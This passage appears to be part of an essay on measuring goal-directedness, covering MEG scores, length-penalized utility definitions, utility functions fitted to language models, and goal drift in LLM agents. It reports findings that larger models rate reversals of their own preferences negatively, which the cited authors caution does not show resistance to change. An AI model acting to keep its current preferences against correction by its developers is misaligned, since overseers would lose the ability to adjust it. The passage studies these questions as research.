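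Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Let the cheese be worth 1 and missing it −1. The best β is log 2, which gives the right probability of 0.8. The mouse scores

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids it gets the same score because the measure allows β to be negative.

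A score of 0 means that the utility function predicts behaviour no better than chance. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and so does one whose moves can't affect whether it gets the cheese. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a mouse that always goes left also scores 0 with respect to cheese. We could predict its moves perfectly, but assuming that it wants or avoids cheese doesn't help us do so.

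Now suppose a mouse goes to the cheese in the first 80 of 100 trials and then, after an illness, avoids it in the last 20. With a single utility function of cheese, this mouse scores 0.19 per trial, the same as the mouse that makes a random mistake in one trial out of five. If we score the two periods separately, the changed mouse scores 0.69 per trial in each, while the careless mouse still scores about 0.19. An agent can therefore get a low score over its whole life either because it pursues one goal weakly or because it pursues several strongly in turn.

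We also can't use MEG to determine whether a goal is a sub-goal. Suppose a person's decisions about money affect her travels only through her savings. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate variable (savings) as for the final one (travel). They call savings a pseudo-terminal goal because she behaves as if she wanted savings for their own sake. So even if a defender is right that all of an agent's goals serve one further goal, the sub-goals may score higher.

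### Choosing the candidates

Using MEG requires specifying a utility function or a class of them. MacDermott and colleagues often take all functions of some chosen variables and report the highest score among them. If those variables include the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score, so they advise leaving the actions out. They note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would not be very insightful.

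Leaving out too many variables is also a mistake. If we add health to the variables, a fixed function that values cheese only before the illness gives the changed mouse 0.69 throughout. Adding the trial number instead gives the same result, but that function is much less useful because it implies that a mouse that never fell ill would also start avoiding cheese at trial 81.

The best-scoring function may also differ from the reward that produced the behaviour. In one experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, an agent crosses a small grid towards a goal region next to a cliff. When they enlarged the region, the optimal agent's score for the true reward fell, because more policies could do well by that reward, but the score for the best function in the class stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest part of the region, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour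 better. If the agent started elsewhere, it might go to other squares, which the narrower function would fail to predict.

*Agents and Devices* needs a list of goals for its experiments, although its general theory gives some probability to every goal that a computer program can specify. Selten's index needs a class of utility functions and a way to count possible behaviours. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* identifies conceptual and technical problems in the definition of MEG and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even if that is right, two people who agree on the variables can still test whether a fixed utility function predicts an agent's behaviour better than a changing one, though the result may not hold for other choices of variables.

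Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, avoids needing a list of candidate utility functions by penalizing each function for its length. In outline, her definition starts with the probability that a randomly chosen program would do at least as well as the agent by a given utility function, with shorter programs more likely to be chosen. If that probability is 2⁻ⁿ, the agent gets n bits, from which we subtract the number of bits needed to write the function down.

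Suppose a random program has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of playing chess as well as a certain machine, and the rules of chess and the aim of winning take 300 bits to describe. The machine's net score for that aim is 1,000 − 300 = 700. A different function could give 1 to histories in which the machine follows its policy. If the policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, a random program has roughly a 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of matching it, but the function also takes about 1,000 bits. The net score is then close to 0, as it should be for a function that only restates the policy.

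For the musician, a function that ranks the guitar higher after concerts takes longer to describe than one that always ranks the violin higher. The extra length isn't justified if it explains only one more trade, but it might be if the same addition also explained her choices among dozens of instruments after different numbers of concerts. No general procedure can find the shortest description of a function, so in practice we have to use approximations, which again require us to choose candidate functions.

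### Utility functions fitted to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utility functions to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

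They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x², which represents inconsistency in the answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as μ_x rises.

This test is demanding because there are 124,750 pairs of outcomes but only 1,000 numbers to fit, so most patterns of answers would not match any such utility function. Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted functions on comparisons not used for fitting and found that accuracy rose steadily with model size. They also looked for preference cycles, which random answers would produce in a quarter of all triples of outcomes. The largest models produced them in less than 1% of triples.

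Other results suggest that the functions are more than a summary of answers to one kind of question. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models also valued a lottery at closer to the average utility of its outcomes. In stories with two steps, they valued the first step roughly according to where it was likely to lead, but not when the stories gave unrealistic probabilities.

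Mazeika and colleagues trained linear formulas to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. For larger models, these formulas predicted choices nearly as well as utility functions fitted to the models' answers. The larger models therefore contain information about how they will rank outcomes, but this doesn't show that they use it to choose.

### Order, wording and context

Mazeika and colleagues combine answers from both orders of the options so that a preference for the letter "A" isn't mistaken for a preference for an outcome. But the combined probability can hide how a model chooses. Suppose a model always picks the parrot when it comes first and picks it 40% of the time when it comes second. The combined probability is 70%, which a fitted function can match perfectly even though it is wrong for both orders. A model that always answers "A" looks indifferent between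 all outcomes, as does one that chooses at random.

Wording and context can matter in the same way. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell examined tests of leading language models' cultural values. They found that both the models' stated values and the values implied by their choices can vary a lot with how the questions are presented. They studied a narrower subject than the 500 outcomes, but the problem is general. If a small change of format reverses a choice, a utility function over outcomes can't fit both answers, and the function we get depends on which format we used.

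In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues calculate from the fitted utilities that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright. They treat the fitted exchange rate as the model's implicit value, but the model may instead rank lives differently when it picks a letter than when it defends an answer in words. To decide between these explanations, we would need to test which better predicts what the model does in a third setting, such as allocating medical supplies.

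The variance σ² allows for some inconsistency, but a regular effect of order or wording is predictable rather than random. A model of the agent that includes this effect will do better than a utility function that doesn't. Sensitivity to wording doesn't show that the agent has no values, since people are also sensitive to wording and nobody concludes that they have none.

### Consistency and constancy

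If a language model gave the same answer in every format, this would show only that its preferences are consistent at one time. Mazeika and colleagues questioned models that weren't learning between questions. The musician would have passed such a test before the concerts and again after them, but with a different utility function each time.

They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum after a delay of up to five years, and found that GPT-4o's answers closely fit a hyperbolic curve, on which value falls quickly over the first few months and more slowly after that. The consumer in Strotz's model, who plans to wait for $15 and then takes the $10, has weights of this shape. If GPT-4o applied its curve afresh each month, it too would sometimes abandon its plans, even though a single formula would produce all its answers on any one day.

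Mazeika and colleagues also changed a model's utilities by training it to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly based on American census data. They report that the change reduced political bias and carried over to new scenarios. A function fitted before this training would have failed to predict some of the model's later choices. A defender of the fixed function may reply that developers imposed the change from outside, as if an engineer had reset the forager. But the original utilities also came from training by people, so this reply would make it hard to say that the fixed goal was ever the model's own.

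In another test, Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models rated reversals of their strong preferences more negatively. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would judge a change of goal the same way. Mazeika and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show that current models actively resist changes. A model that rates a description of change negatively may still change a good deal when it learns.

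To measure constancy, researchers have to follow an agent over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), gave agents an explicit goal and then exposed them to pressure towards competing goals. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word) in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some degree. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text as that text became longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so current systems may drift more or less.

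This kind of study measures how far an agent departs from its assigned goal. An agent that drifts may have adopted a new goal, or it may have become worse at pursuing the old one, like the careless mouse. It could also have had a different goal from the start, such as doing whatever fits the text so far, that happened to agree with its instructions at first. To distinguish these explanations, we need to work out what each one predicts before we see the agent drift.

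### Testing the claim on a learning agent

Suppose we can make many copies of a program that chooses instruments as the musician does. Before any copy hears a concert, we offer the copies trades at different prices and fit a utility function to some of their choices. We test the function on the remaining choices, then record what it predicts the copies will choose after each kind of learning. Someone defending a fixed utility function may include any variable in it, such as health or accumulated past listening, but must say in advance how that variable affects utility and how we will measure it.

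We then randomly assign the copies different histories. Some hear ten guitar concerts, some hear five, some hear violin recitals, and some hear nothing. Another group learns only facts, for example that the violin's strings break easily. A fixed utility function can account for changed choices in this last group, since the copies' beliefs have changed. For the other groups, we describe the instruments in full at every trade, so that differences in their choices are less likely to come from different beliefs about the instruments.

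The rival theory is a model of the update rule. Suppose that in the copies that heard ten concerts, the guitar's score rose from $10 to $30 while the violin's stayed at $20. From this we estimate that each concert adds $2 to the guitar's score. After five concerts, both instruments should score $20, so the rival theory predicts that half the copies will choose each one when trading is free. The original function still puts the violin $10 ahead. Suppose that, with the usual noise in the copies' choices, it predicts that 90% will choose the violin.

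If 55 out of 100 copies choose the violin, the average logarithm of the probability that each theory gave to the choices is

fixed function: 0.55 log 0.9 + 0.45 log 0.1 = −1.09,

update rule: log 0.5 = −0.69.

The update rule predicts better than the fixed function, by 0.40 per choice. The comparison is fair because neither theory was fitted to the copies with five concerts. If 90 of those copies had chosen the violin, the fixed function would have predicted better, scoring −0.33 per choice against −0.69 for the update rule.

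A defender of a fixed utility function who specified a stock of past listening in advance might predict the same trades as the update rule. We could then offer new copies free tickets to the concerts, as we did with the musician. If the copies refused despite knowing how the concerts would affect their choices, that would be evidence against a fixed taste for appreciation.

The same design would work for language models. Researchers could fit utilities to a model, as Mazeika and colleagues did, and then let copies of it keep notes through different long tasks or give them different further training. Some copies should do equally long tasks unrelated to the outcomes, to separate the effect of learning from that of a longer text. They should then ask about every pair of outcomes in both orders and score each order separately.

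Some copies may also change how they learn. After enough concerts, a copy might stop responding to how often it has heard an instrument and start to care about how rare the instrument is. The $2 rule would then fail as well, and we would need a model of how the rule changes. We could test that model the same way, by fitting it to copies with some histories and using it to predict the choices of copies with other histories.
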